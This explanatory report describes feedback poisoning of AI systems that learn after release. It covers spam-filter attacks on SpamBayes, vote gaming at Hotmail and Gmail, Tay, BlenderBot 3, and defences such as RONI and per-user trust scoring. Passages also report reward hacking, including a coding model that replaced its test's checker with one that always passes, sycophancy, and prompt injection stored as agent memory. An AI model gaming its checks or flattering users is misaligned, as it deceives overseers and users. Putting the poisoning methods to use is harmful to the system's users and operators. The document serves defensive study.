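# Manipulating AI systems that learn from feedback after release

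## How a released system learns from feedback, and where an attacker can reach it

Many AI systems keep learning after release. A spam filter learns from the messages that people report as junk, a social network's ranking system from clicks and shares, and a chatbot from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers. A feedback signal is a record of how people or the environment responded to a system's output, which the developer then uses to change the system. In online learning, the developer repeatedly updates a system with data from its own use, either after every interaction or in frequent batches.

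Learning from feedback keeps a system current as, for example, spam changes from year to year, but it also lets outsiders influence what the system learns. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) wrote of spam filters and intrusion detectors that their "adaptability is also a vulnerability", because an attacker can design the data from which the system will learn. Feedback poisoning means supplying false or selected feedback so that a system learns what the attacker wants. A system can also get worse without an attacker, and the two cases can look much the same to the developer.

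### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with vote buttons. A user asks what to take for a cold, and the chatbot answers. The rule it uses to choose an answer is called its policy, which here is a large neural network that makes some answers more probable than others. The user presses thumbs up, and the company stores the question, the answer and the vote.

Next, developers must turn the vote into something a training program can use, usually a reward, which is a number that training pushes the system to make as large as possible. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that learns by trial and error. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but after many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.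 The thermostat's reward comes from a thermometer. No instrument measures whether advice about a cold is good, so the chatbot's developers rely on people's reactions instead, which may be dishonest.

People vote only on answers they see, but training produces many new ones. Developers therefore often train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the procedure into turning human preference rankings into a numerical reward and then adjusting the language model to make preferred answers more likely. Preference tuning is the broader term for training a language model on judgements of which answers are better, either through a reward model or directly. A false vote used to train a reward model can affect the predicted ratings of answers nobody voted on.

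Finally, the company trains the chatbot on the new batch and releases the result. A careful company first checks that the new version correctly handles every example in a fixed, curated test set. The new version answers somewhat differently, users react to the different answers, and their reactions make up the next batch, so an error can grow from one update to the next. If false votes lead the chatbot to recommend an herbal remedy a little more often, the remedy's promoters get more recommendations to vote up.

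The simplest learner of this kind is a bandit, named after the slot machine. It repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward for that option. Its regret is the reward it lost by not choosing the best option every time. If the chatbot is choosing among three stock answers about colds and a few early false votes make the best one look poor, it may stop showing that answer and never collect the honest votes that would have corrected the mistake. Designers guard against this by making the learner keep trying options that look poor. The term "bandit" also applies to full language models because, as Lambert points out, preference tuning usually assigns one reward to a whole answer, which makes each answer a single pick.

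A product with a vote button may not use the votes for training. According to Lambert, some companies use such preferences to train future models and others use them only to compare models, and professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular language models. Anyone assessing an attack on a real product first has to establish that the feedback is used in training.

### What an update changes, and how often

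Retraining a neural network changes its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. The false votes in favour of the remedy affect many weights, so the damage is hard to find and undo. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, warns in its entry on training data poisoning that the resulting behaviour may persist after the poisoned data is removed. If it does, deleting the false votes is not enough, and the company must retrain the system or go back to an earlier version.

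Other systems change only a score or a ranking. A spam filter may keep a number for each word, and a social network may move a post up or down according to the reactions it gets. An operator who still has the underlying counts can subtract the false reports and recompute the score or ranking.

Stored memory is the third thing feedback can change. It matters most for agents, systems in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists an agent's prompts and memory, its tools and how its parts fit together as things that can change alongside the weights. In the methods compared in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), the agent carries out a task, observes the feedback, updates a lasting record and uses that record later, much as the chatbot does. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a record contributes only when the agent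 reuses it, so an attacker's false note does nothing until the agent retrieves it. One note may be enough, because some of the methods in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* draw a rule from a single task. Others activate a rule only after several tasks have supported it, which should make a false rule harder to plant.

Memories and scores can change after each interaction. The developers of at least one coding agent retrain it on its users' reactions every few hours. Developers have traditionally updated large language models more slowly, with months between major versions. Lambert describes a typical contract for paid preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with much of the training coming afterward. Fast updating lets an attacker see within hours whether a trick worked and adjust it, and it gives the developer less time to inspect the data. An attacker facing a slow cycle has to guess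 which data the developer will use and then wait.

An attacker can also benefit from working slowly. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied a detector that learns what normal traffic on a computer network looks like and retrains every week. Their simulated attacker added junk traffic and increased the amount each week by a constant factor between 1.01 and 1.15, so the detector came to accept larger and larger disturbances as normal. The researchers called this boiling frog poisoning. With the faster schedules (1.05 and 1.15), the detector missed many more of the later attacks within a few weeks. The slower schedules needed many weeks to get as far but were harder to notice. A check that compares each version of the detector only with the one before it would be poorly suited to catching such gradual changes.

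### Who might falsify feedback, and at what cost

Attackers have different goals. A vandal who wants to degrade the chatbot votes for nonsense. MITRE notes that such attacks can lead the operator to waste money on repairs and on doing the system's work by hand. The maker of the herbal remedy wants to promote one output and benefits if the rest of the chatbot keeps working well. Other attackers may want to harm a third party. Barreno and colleagues imagine a merchant who gets a security filter to block customers from reaching a competitor's web store. With the chatbot, a merchant could organize downvotes of answers that name a rival's product. This would barely change the chatbot's average quality, so others may notice the attack before the operator does.

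The attacker's access matters as much as the aim. An ordinary chatbot user can ask questions and vote but sees nothing of the training. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack from this position a black-box attack, meaning one made with little or no knowledge of the system's insides. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) says that research on poisoned preference data had typically assumed a much stronger attacker, who controls both the question and the answers being compared. It examines users who can only give feedback on what the model has already written, and who therefore control the label but not the text. Spammers, by contrast, write their own messages but, as Barreno and colleagues observe, cannot choose the labels when people label the training data carefully by hand.

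An attacker can run many fake accounts to make their own feedback look like the opinion of a crowd. MITRE grades account creation as a "Realized" technique, rather than "Demonstrated" or "Feasible". A paid labeller doesn't need fake accounts, because the company has asked for the labeller's judgements and intends to train on them. NIST includes human feedback among the stages of training open to poisoning, since developers may deliberately gather it from many people. An insider can rewrite the records or the code that computes the reward. Researchers call it reward poisoning when an attacker alters the reward itself.

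The attack budget is how much the attacker must falsify, which can be measured in examples, accounts or total change to the reward. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack efficient if it achieves a lot with little poisoned data, and persistent if its effect survives new conditions such as further training on clean data. The poisoning ratio is the attacker's share of the training data. Two hundred false votes are 0.2 per cent of a batch of 100,000 but 10 per cent of a batch of 2,000, so the same effort can have more effect when updates are small and frequent, at least until later honest batches dilute it.

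However, the overall ratio can understate an attacker's influence on a rare subject. If only thirty honest users a month ask about colds, two hundred false votes on that subject outnumber theirs, however large the whole batch is. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a spam filter that scores individual words. The scores of rare words rest on little evidence, so a few attack messages shift them. But those shifts affect little later mail, because rare words seldom appear in it.

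### Four causes of drift

Drift is a gradual change in a system's behaviour over successive updates. Suppose that after some months the chatbot recommends the herbal remedy to nearly everyone with a cold. False feedback from the remedy's maker is one of four possible explanations.

Users may vote honestly and still favour a wrong answer, for example because they like to hear that a remedy they already believe in works. Lambert lists sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement with the user's stated beliefs, among the biases that models pick up from human judgements, along with preferences for long answers and certain kinds of formatting. The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Removing fake accounts doesn't solve this problem, because the votes come from real users.

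In reward hacking, the system itself finds a way to score well without doing what its designers intended. The chatbot might pad its answers because the reward model overrates length. *RH-Detect* (2026), a collection of such behaviour for testing detectors, includes a starker example from coding, in which a model that could edit the test file for its own task replaced the checking function with one that always passes. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a pattern in which early attempts at a shortcut fail and the policy goes back to solving the task. The shortcut returns when it earns more reward than further honest improvement, so testing only once could miss it.

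The line between biased feedback and reward hacking is blurry. *RH-Detect* classifies sycophancy as reward hacking, whereas Lambert treats it as a bias in the data. Considering the remedy helps distinguish the two problems. If people sincerely prefer the bad answer, the developer needs a different kind of feedback, but if the system exploits a gap between measured and actual preferences, the developer needs a better measure.

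The users, or what they want, may also have changed. A bad flu season may lead people to want different advice, or the service may open in a country where herbal remedies are more popular. Barreno and colleagues note that many learning methods assume future data will resemble the training data, and that real data often breaks this assumption without any attacker. *Controllable AI* distinguishes a reward that has become outdated from one that a system exploits. For outdated rewards, it reports a simple remedy from earlier research, which gives older preference data progressively less weight and keeps regret within a provable bound. This remedy can weaken security, because a burst of recent false votes would also carry more weight.

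Developers also commonly penalise the new policy for moving too far from a trusted earlier version. According to *Controllable AI*, this limits drift but does not fix an outdated or exploitable reward. The penalty also cannot distinguish dishonest feedback from a real change in preferences.

### Attacks that enter elsewhere

One attack closely related to feedback poisoning targets pretraining, the stage when developers first train a large language model on text gathered from the internet. An attacker can plant false pages among that text. Some training sets are published as lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how attackers may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. This is also poisoning, but it doesn't depend on the feedback loop, so nobody has to use the system or react to its output.

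The other related attack is prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions into text that a model reads, for example by hiding them in a web page that the model will summarise. NIST classes this as an attack on a system in use, separate from attacks on training. The instructions can do serious harm in that conversation, but they don't change the weights, so the next user gets the same model.

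An attack on one conversation can become an attack on what the agent learns if the agent has stored memory. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* counts a change as a true update only if it has a lasting effect on the policy, rather than making the agent follow an instruction for the moment. A hidden instruction can have that lasting effect if the agent reads it, saves it as a lesson from a successful task and retrieves it a week later.

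## Spam filters and false reports from spammers

Mail services such as Gmail let users report a message as spam or mark a legitimate message in the junk folder as "not spam". Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, described how Google used these clicks. Gmail counted the spam and legitimate mail coming from each source, such as an internet address or a domain name, and turned the counts into a reputation score. If a source had a very low score, Gmail immediately labelled its mail as spam. The clicks also supplied examples to a program that worked out new rules for recognising spam. In its guidelines for bulk mail, Google Cloud warns senders that manual spam reports are a strong signal to treat their future mail as spam.

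Most people rarely click "spam" or "not spam". Those who do are correcting the filter's mistakes, and many users hardly ever check the junk folder for mistakes. Taylor and colleagues worried that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, and the developers treat unreported mail as legitimate, most copies of that spam will enter the training data with the wrong label. Honest "not spam" clicks are also so scarce that a spammer may not need many false ones to outnumber them.

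Spammers can send false reports to a spam filter because anyone can open a free mail account. They send a campaign to their own accounts as well as to strangers, then mark the copies in their own junk folders as "not spam". Mail services try to stop mass sign-ups with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Taylor and colleagues saw spammers open thousands of accounts by passing the puzzles to people, some paid and others tricked into helping.

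A spammer can also do damage without casting a single false vote, by writing mail that misleads the filter when honest people report it.

### How ordinary words can poison a filter

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this approach in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over its headers. The organisation always correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam.

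SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). Let a be the fraction of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and b the fraction of legitimate messages that contain it. The raw score is

raw score = a / (a + b)

A word that has appeared only once or twice tells the filter little, so SpamBayes pulls its score towards a starting value x:

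score = (s × x + n × raw score) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets how strongly the starting value counts.

Suppose the training data holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "agenda" appears in one spam message and ten legitimate ones. Its raw score is 1/11, or 0.09. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, its final score is 0.13, so the word counts as good evidence that a message is legitimate. The attacker then sends 101 messages containing "agenda", and the organisation adds them to the training data as spam. The word now appears in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, and its final score rises to 0.91. The same attack has less effect on a common word. If "meeting" initially appeared in 20 spam and 200 legitimate messages, its final score would rise only from 0.09 to 0.37.

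To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words with scores far from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the scores by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent pieces of evidence. For m words, it calculates

H = 1 − F(−2 × the sum of the logarithms of the word scores)

where F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. H is close to 1 when the words look like spam. A second number, S, comes from the same formula with each score replaced by 1 minus the score, and is close to 1 when the words look legitimate. The message's score is (1 + H − S) / 2. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

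A message with ten words that each score 0.1 gets a total score close to 0. If an attack raises five of those words to 0.9, H and S become equal, so the message scores exactly 0.5 and is classified as "unsure". An attacker can therefore move a message out of the legitimate category by changing the scores of only some of its words.

Nelson and colleagues first tried a dictionary attack. Raising a word's score can never lower a message's score, so the ideal attack message would contain every possible word. They approximated it with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and, more successfully, with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, including slang and common misspellings. The training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a collection built around the email archive of the energy company Enron. Adding 101 attack messages made from the Usenet words, about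 1 per cent of the training set, caused the filter to misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. Someone who keeps losing real mail is likely to turn the filter off, and will then see the spammer's advertisements.

The 1 per cent figure understates the attack's size, because the messages were very long. When the Usenet attack made up 2 per cent of the messages, it contained about 6.4 times as many words as the original training set. An operator could easily spot the attack by checking message lengths, although the researchers thought attackers could adapt to such checks.

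The targeted version, called the focused attack, needs far fewer words. For instance, a contractor who wants to hide a competitor's bid could send the customer spam containing the names of the competitor's company, products and employees. Nelson and colleagues added 300 such messages to an inbox of 5,000 (6 per cent, although the paper gives 16) and tried to hide 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages. When the attacker guessed only 30 per cent of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60 per cent of the targets. A partial guess can work because the spam scores of the guessed words rise sharply, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

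### Two defences tested on SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues' more successful defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it. The operator trains one small filter without the message and another with it, then compares their mistakes on mail with known labels. If the message causes many extra mistakes, the operator leaves it out of the training data.

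Barreno and colleagues later tested RONI on inboxes of about 1,000 messages. It rejected every dictionary attack message, along with about 3 per cent of ordinary mail. When there was no attack, the filter with RONI classified 95 per cent of legitimate mail correctly, down from 97 per cent without it. It caught 87 per cent of spam, up from 80 per cent, perhaps because RONI had removed some ordinary messages that made the filter less accurate. The main drawback was the extra computation, which made training about a hundred times slower. RONI may also slow the filter's response to new spam, because it can reject a user's first correct report of a new type if that spam resembles legitimate mail in the training set.

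RONI was much weaker against focused attacks, because they target a future message that may look nothing like those in the quiz set. Barreno and colleagues let the attacker supply 1 per cent of the inbox and guess half of each target's words. The filter classified 6 per cent of the targets as legitimate without RONI and 19 per cent with it. Even when the attacker guessed every word, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages.

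The other defence adjusts the cut-offs between legitimate, unsure and spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half of the data and used its scores on the other half to choose new cut-offs. In a preliminary experiment, the filter no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam. But it labelled almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1 per cent of the data, so users would have had to sort the spam themselves.

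### False votes at Hotmail and Gmail

The SpamBayes experiments used archived mail and a simulated attacker. Microsoft described a real case in 2010, when it sued Boris Mizhen and others over spam sent to Hotmail, its free mail service. *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) sets out Microsoft's allegation that the defendants opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* adds that, according to the complaint, they moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day out of junk folders. One of Mizhen's associates allegedly then told Microsoft that the mail could not be spam, because statistics showed users moving it out of junk folders. Microsoft believed this and unblocked the mail. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but they include Microsoft's admission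 that the trick worked on its own staff.

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, found the same tactic, which they called vote gaming, in four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. Here the spammers used programs to control accounts they had taken over from other people. Their "not spam" votes let the internet addresses that sent the spam keep operating for longer. The researchers' method of grouping related accounts identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17 per cent.

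Elie Bursztein, who then led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to skew Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Bursztein did not disclose whether the attempts skewed the filter, or by how much. The account also leaves out how many reports and accounts the spammers used, how much extra spam reached inboxes and how Google noticed the attacks. It shows that spammers tried to poison Gmail's training data on a large scale, but not that they succeeded. The SpamBayes results can't show whether the attempts worked, because Gmail combines several classifiers with a reputation system and other checks. Mail providers have a reason to keep such details private. Francisco Jáñez-Martino,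 a spam researcher at the University of León, told the Daily Dot that publishing a filter's workings would give away clues for getting around it.

### Limiting the effect of false reports

Bursztein recommends preventing a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. The operator can cap the number of examples each user contributes or give each further report from the same user less weight. If each report counted half as much as the user's previous one, one account would always have less influence than two full reports, no matter how many it sent.

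Spammers can respond to a cap on reports per account by getting more accounts. *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* (Claburn, 2010) reported Microsoft's allegation that one defendant created verified Hotmail accounts for as little as $15 per thousand. With a cap of ten reports a day per account, 200,000 false reports a day would require 20,000 accounts, or $300 at that price. A cap therefore works better if the operator can also recognise accounts under common control, as Ramachandran and colleagues tried to do. Stolen accounts make this harder because their owners have used them honestly, perhaps for years.

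The operator can also compare a newly trained filter with the old one before releasing it. In a dark launch, both filters process the same live mail, but only the old one's decisions take effect. A sudden rise in mail that only the new filter lets through is a reason to investigate. A small campaign may not cause a noticeable rise. If an attack makes the new filter accept a campaign that accounts for one message in a thousand, and nothing else has changed, the two filters still agree on 99.9 per cent of all mail. Retraining on honest reports also produces disagreements, because spam keeps changing, and these can hide the campaign. Comparing the new filter with a much older version too can help expose gradual attacks such as boiling frog poisoning.

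A fixed test set lets the operator judge every update by the same standard. Bursztein's version, a "golden dataset", contains both known attacks and normal content. If false reports have taught the filter to accept a familiar scam, the new version will fail the test and the old one will stay in place. Cursor, whose coding agent is discussed in a later section, also tests retrained versions before release. Like RONI's quiz set, a fixed test set can miss an attack on a kind of message it doesn't include. It also goes out of date as spam changes. Adding recent user reports would keep it current, but attackers could then corrupt the test too unless someone checked the labels.

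### Reports against innocent senders

False reports can also harm legitimate senders and publishers. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponisation, and says attackers use it to take revenge, damage competitors or cover their tracks. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's mobile app to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein also found a black-market post explaining how to use Google against a competitor. Coordinated blocking on Twitter raises the same problem.

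Bursztein advises operators not to let reports trigger penalties directly. They should first assess whether the reports are authentic, then combine them with other evidence. If a hundred new accounts suddenly report a shop's newsletter while its long-standing readers keep opening it, the operator should investigate rather than block the newsletter automatically. Operators should also be careful about blaming whoever appears to benefit from an attack, because Bursztein had seen attackers buy fake likes for other people's content, either to hide their own activity or to get innocent users penalised.

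Checking takes time, though, and Taylor and colleagues noted that the source and content of a phishing campaign (mail that tries to steal passwords or other private information) can change every hour. When someone proposed acting only after at least two complaints about a source, Ramasubramanian (2009), in *Yahoo and their mail filters*, replied that spammers could get around the rule by "horizontally scaling", or spreading their mail over so many sources that few of them drew a second complaint. Human review can also fail. In the Hotmail case, Microsoft's staff allegedly relied on the statistics that the spammers had falsified.

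Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*, reported that US political committees could avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering from 8 September if they met certain requirements, including keeping their spam rate below 0.3 per cent. If that rate is the share of messages that recipients report, 300 reports would reach the limit for a mailing of 100,000. A rival's supporters would therefore have a reason to sign up for a campaign's emails and report them. This is only a possible abuse, and Horne was writing before the programme began.

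### Paid services that fake engagement

Companies now openly sell a service, called email warm-up, that is similar to what Microsoft accused Mizhen of doing. They market it to businesses that want to send unsolicited sales messages from new domains. Mailwarm advertised in 2026 that it had more than 50,000 mailboxes, and that its automated accounts could open messages, reply to them and retrieve them from spam folders. The opens and replies fake other signs of interest that a mail provider might use to check whether "not spam" votes are real.

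In September 2026 Validity, which sells email marketing software and reputation data, launched Heatwave, a blocklist of domains with this kind of faked engagement that already had more than a million entries. According to Validity, warm-up services register domains resembling a customer's own and exchange artificial messages, clicks and replies between fake accounts, which sends false signals to providers such as Gmail and Outlook. Validity also warned that some companies may not know about warm-up done in their name because a subcontractor arranged it. Blocking every listed domain could therefore punish businesses that didn't choose to deceive anyone.

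M3AAWG, the industry's main anti-abuse group, had already called artificial engagement "particularly egregious" in a November 2025 position paper quoted in emailexpert's *The Deliverability Schism*. Its members include Google, Microsoft, Apple and Yahoo, according to Spam Resource's *New M3AAWG publication* (2025). Daniel Shnaider, chief executive of the warm-up company Warmy.io, told emailexpert that simulated engagement isn't manipulation. He argued that mail providers' AI filters are getting stricter and that new senders need to establish some trust before real users take over. New senders do face that problem, but a filter can't learn from simulated replies whether real recipients want the mail.

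Google has also acted against the warm-up services. GMass, which sells software for sending bulk email through Gmail, said Google told it to shut down its warm-up system or lose access to the interface that connects its software to Gmail.

Validity's figure of a million domains indicates how common the practice appears to be. The company did not say how much unwanted mail reached inboxes as a result, or how much the false signals changed any provider's filter. EmailKarma cautioned that nobody yet knew how much weight mail providers would give to a Heatwave listing.

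## Two public chatbots that learned from conversation: Tay and BlenderBot 3

A chatbot that learns from conversation may repeat to one user what it picked up from another. There is little evidence for the usual explanation that this is what went wrong with Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Meta's BlenderBot 3, released in 2022, is less famous but much better documented, because its developers published the conversations, the votes and the results of training on them.

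### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft designed Tay to write like a young American woman and to amuse the people who messaged it. The company built the chatbot from filtered public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Walker (2016), writing in *Reason*, quoted a developer who boasted to BuzzFeed on launch day that "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets". Microsoft had some reason for confidence, since its similar Chinese chatbot, Xiaoice, had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident.

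Users of 4chan started a thread about Tay on the day it launched. Within hours Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not name.

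On 30 March Microsoft put Tay back online by accident during testing. It got stuck in a loop, tweeting several times a second that someone was too fast and should take a rest, and Microsoft took it offline again. A successor called Zo followed in December.

### Did users retrain Tay?

Many accounts assume that Tay learned from its conversations with users. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a scholarly article about how people viewed Tay, describes it as learning from its interactions with Twitter users. Microsoft also suggested this in its first statement, explaining that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" (Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*). But a spokesperson later explained, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, that users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which could mean something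 much simpler than learning.

The simpler possibility is that Tay had a command for repeating text. If someone told it to "repeat after me", it would post whatever that person wrote next. The user could then share a screenshot of only the last message, and Tay would seem to have come up with it. The security writer Davi Ottenheimer argued for this explanation in *Repeat After Me* (2016), claiming to have analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that dictation was almost always the cause. However, Ottenheimer published only a small, non-random sample, so nobody can check that finding.

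Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, tried to trace the command's origin in *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016). Thomas linked it to AIML, a language for writing chatbot rules by hand, after a reader recalled chatroom bots from the late 1990s that had the same feature. Such a rule involves no learning. The link is plausible, but it is based on a resemblance between Tay and older bots, and Microsoft never disclosed whether the command was built in.

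Dictation can't explain all of Tay's offensive tweets. The Verge, which Ottenheimer cited in support of the dictation explanation, searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest ones copied users. But The Verge also reported, in an article carried by Zeus News, that some of the weirder ones had come out unprompted. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, for example, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Asked about the Holocaust in another conversation, Tay denied that it had happened.

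These replies show that Tay could produce offensive text without a user dictating it, but not that it had learned the text from users that day. The words might have come from the data Microsoft collected before launch. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* points out that Microsoft described this data only as "public data", so outsiders couldn't look for the phrases there. The best evidence that Tay learned from users is its design. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) objects to the word "learning" for Tay, but it too reports that Microsoft designed the system to incorporate text from its conversations. Tay could have done this by storing phrases for reuse, without retraining a neural network.

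MITRE ATLAS nevertheless lists the case as "Tay Poisoning", with 4chan users as the attackers, and classifies it as a real incident rather than a research exercise. Its account combines the two explanations, saying that users gave the repeat command so often that they skewed Tay's training data towards abuse, which Tay then repeated unprompted to innocent users. This could have happened if Tay stored the dictated text. But the entry's references are Microsoft's apology, two incident databases and a magazine article, none of which is a record of what Tay stored or how it changed. Showing poisoning would require either such records from Microsoft or examples of Tay giving strangers a distinctive phrase that earlier users had taught it.

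The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. Microsoft could have stopped users from dictating tweets by deleting one command, but that would not have removed anything Tay had already learned from their messages. Public evidence indicates that many of the tweets were dictated, while feedback poisoning is possible but unproven.

### How BlenderBot 3 collected feedback

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public website in August 2022. The largest version had 175 billion parameters (the weights of its neural network). It could search the internet and keep notes about the person it was talking to. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) called their approach continual learning, but they planned to train the model in large batches rather than update it continuously as people talked to it. Trolls could therefore fill the next batch with abuse, but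 this wouldn't change the model's parameters until Meta trained it on that batch.

Each BlenderBot 3 reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A user who chose thumbs down could say why, for example that the reply was off topic, nonsensical or rude. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it should have done better. Users could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data. A separate safety classifier, a model trained to recognise offensive text, checked both sides of the conversation. If it flagged a message, the chatbot changed the subject.

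Shuster and colleagues had Tay in mind when they warned that some users would be adversarial. They planned to filter the data by looking at each user's overall behaviour, using methods some of them had just tested.

### Judging users by their whole record

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SafetyMix, a test in which simulated users submit messages and label each one safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from their labels. The messages came from an existing collection, written by paid workers, of both ordinary messages and deliberately difficult ones, such as insults without swear words. Each simulated user contributed about ten messages. The training set had only 200 messages, which kept the task from being too easy.

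Honest users, whom the researchers call helpers, label everything correctly. Half of the users in each experiment were trolls of one kind:

- Standard trolls reverse 80 per cent of their labels.
- Master trolls do the same with difficult messages.
- Lazy trolls often label at random.
- Safe trolls call everything safe.
- Unsafe trolls call everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls submit only difficult unsafe messages and call them all safe.

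Ju and colleagues looked for suspicious labels by splitting the training data into parts. They trained a model on all the parts but one, used it to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeated this until every message had a prediction. The simplest filter drops each message whose label differs from the prediction. A per-user filter drops all messages from any user whose labels differ from the predictions too often, measured as a share of that user's messages.

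A user's record helps because any single prediction from the model is unreliable. Suppose the model's predictions conflict with 20 per cent of a helper's labels and 70 per cent of a troll's. Dropping every message with a conflict would lose a fifth of the helpers' messages and keep 30 per cent of the trolls'. But if each user has ten messages and the model's errors are independent, rejecting every user with five or more conflicts would remove about 95 per cent of trolls and only 3 per cent of helpers.

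Rejecting whole users removed too much data, because it also threw away the labels that trolls had got right. With standard trolls, it left the final classifier with an error rate of 23 per cent, against 19 per cent for the filter that judged each message alone. The best results came from rejecting the worst users and then dropping disputed messages from everyone else. The table gives the final classifier's error rates on clean test messages, where guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. The last column shows the ideal case, in which the researchers used their knowledge of who had mislabelled what to remove the trolls' bad data.

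| Users mixed with helpers | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by user and message | Ideal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard trolls | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

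The combined filter found 83 per cent of the labels that standard trolls had falsified. Only 54 per cent of what it removed was mislabelled, so it also discarded a lot of good data. Filtering was still worthwhile when half the users were trolls, but it made the classifier slightly worse when there were none.

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which gives each message a trust score:

trust = α × f(message) + (1 − α) × (average f of the user's other messages)

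Here f is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose, and α sets how much the message itself counts. With α = 0.5, a doubtful message with f = 0.6 gets a trust score of 0.75 if the user's other messages average 0.9. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.4, and a cut-off of 0.5 would remove the message. This method reduced the error from standard trolls to 15 per cent, and it did no harm when everyone was honest.

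Gaslight trolls defeated all of these methods. The training data contained no correctly labelled messages like theirs, so the model could not learn that the labels were wrong. Most of the filters gave worse results than no filter at all. This is a serious gap because Ju and colleagues considered such behaviour realistic. An attacker with one narrow aim, such as getting a filter to accept a particular coded insult, might behave similarly.

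The researchers then tried the softer method on real BlenderBot 3 conversations. Paid workers judged 527 messages from 81 conversations, and considering a person's other messages made it easier to identify the bad ones. However, the experiment only tested whether the method could find offensive or otherwise poor messages, not false votes.

Judging people by their record has other weaknesses that SafetyMix doesn't measure. Trolls can get around this method with fake or stolen accounts, and an honest user with unusual views may disagree with the model as often as a troll does. Capping each user's influence, as in spam filtering, avoids the second problem because the cap doesn't depend on whether the user agrees with anyone.

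### What the public conversations contained

A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues followed up with *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), which analysed 227,637 conversations from BlenderBot 3's first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. By that measure, 26 per cent of conversations were adversarial, and these contained 29 per cent of the messages people wrote.

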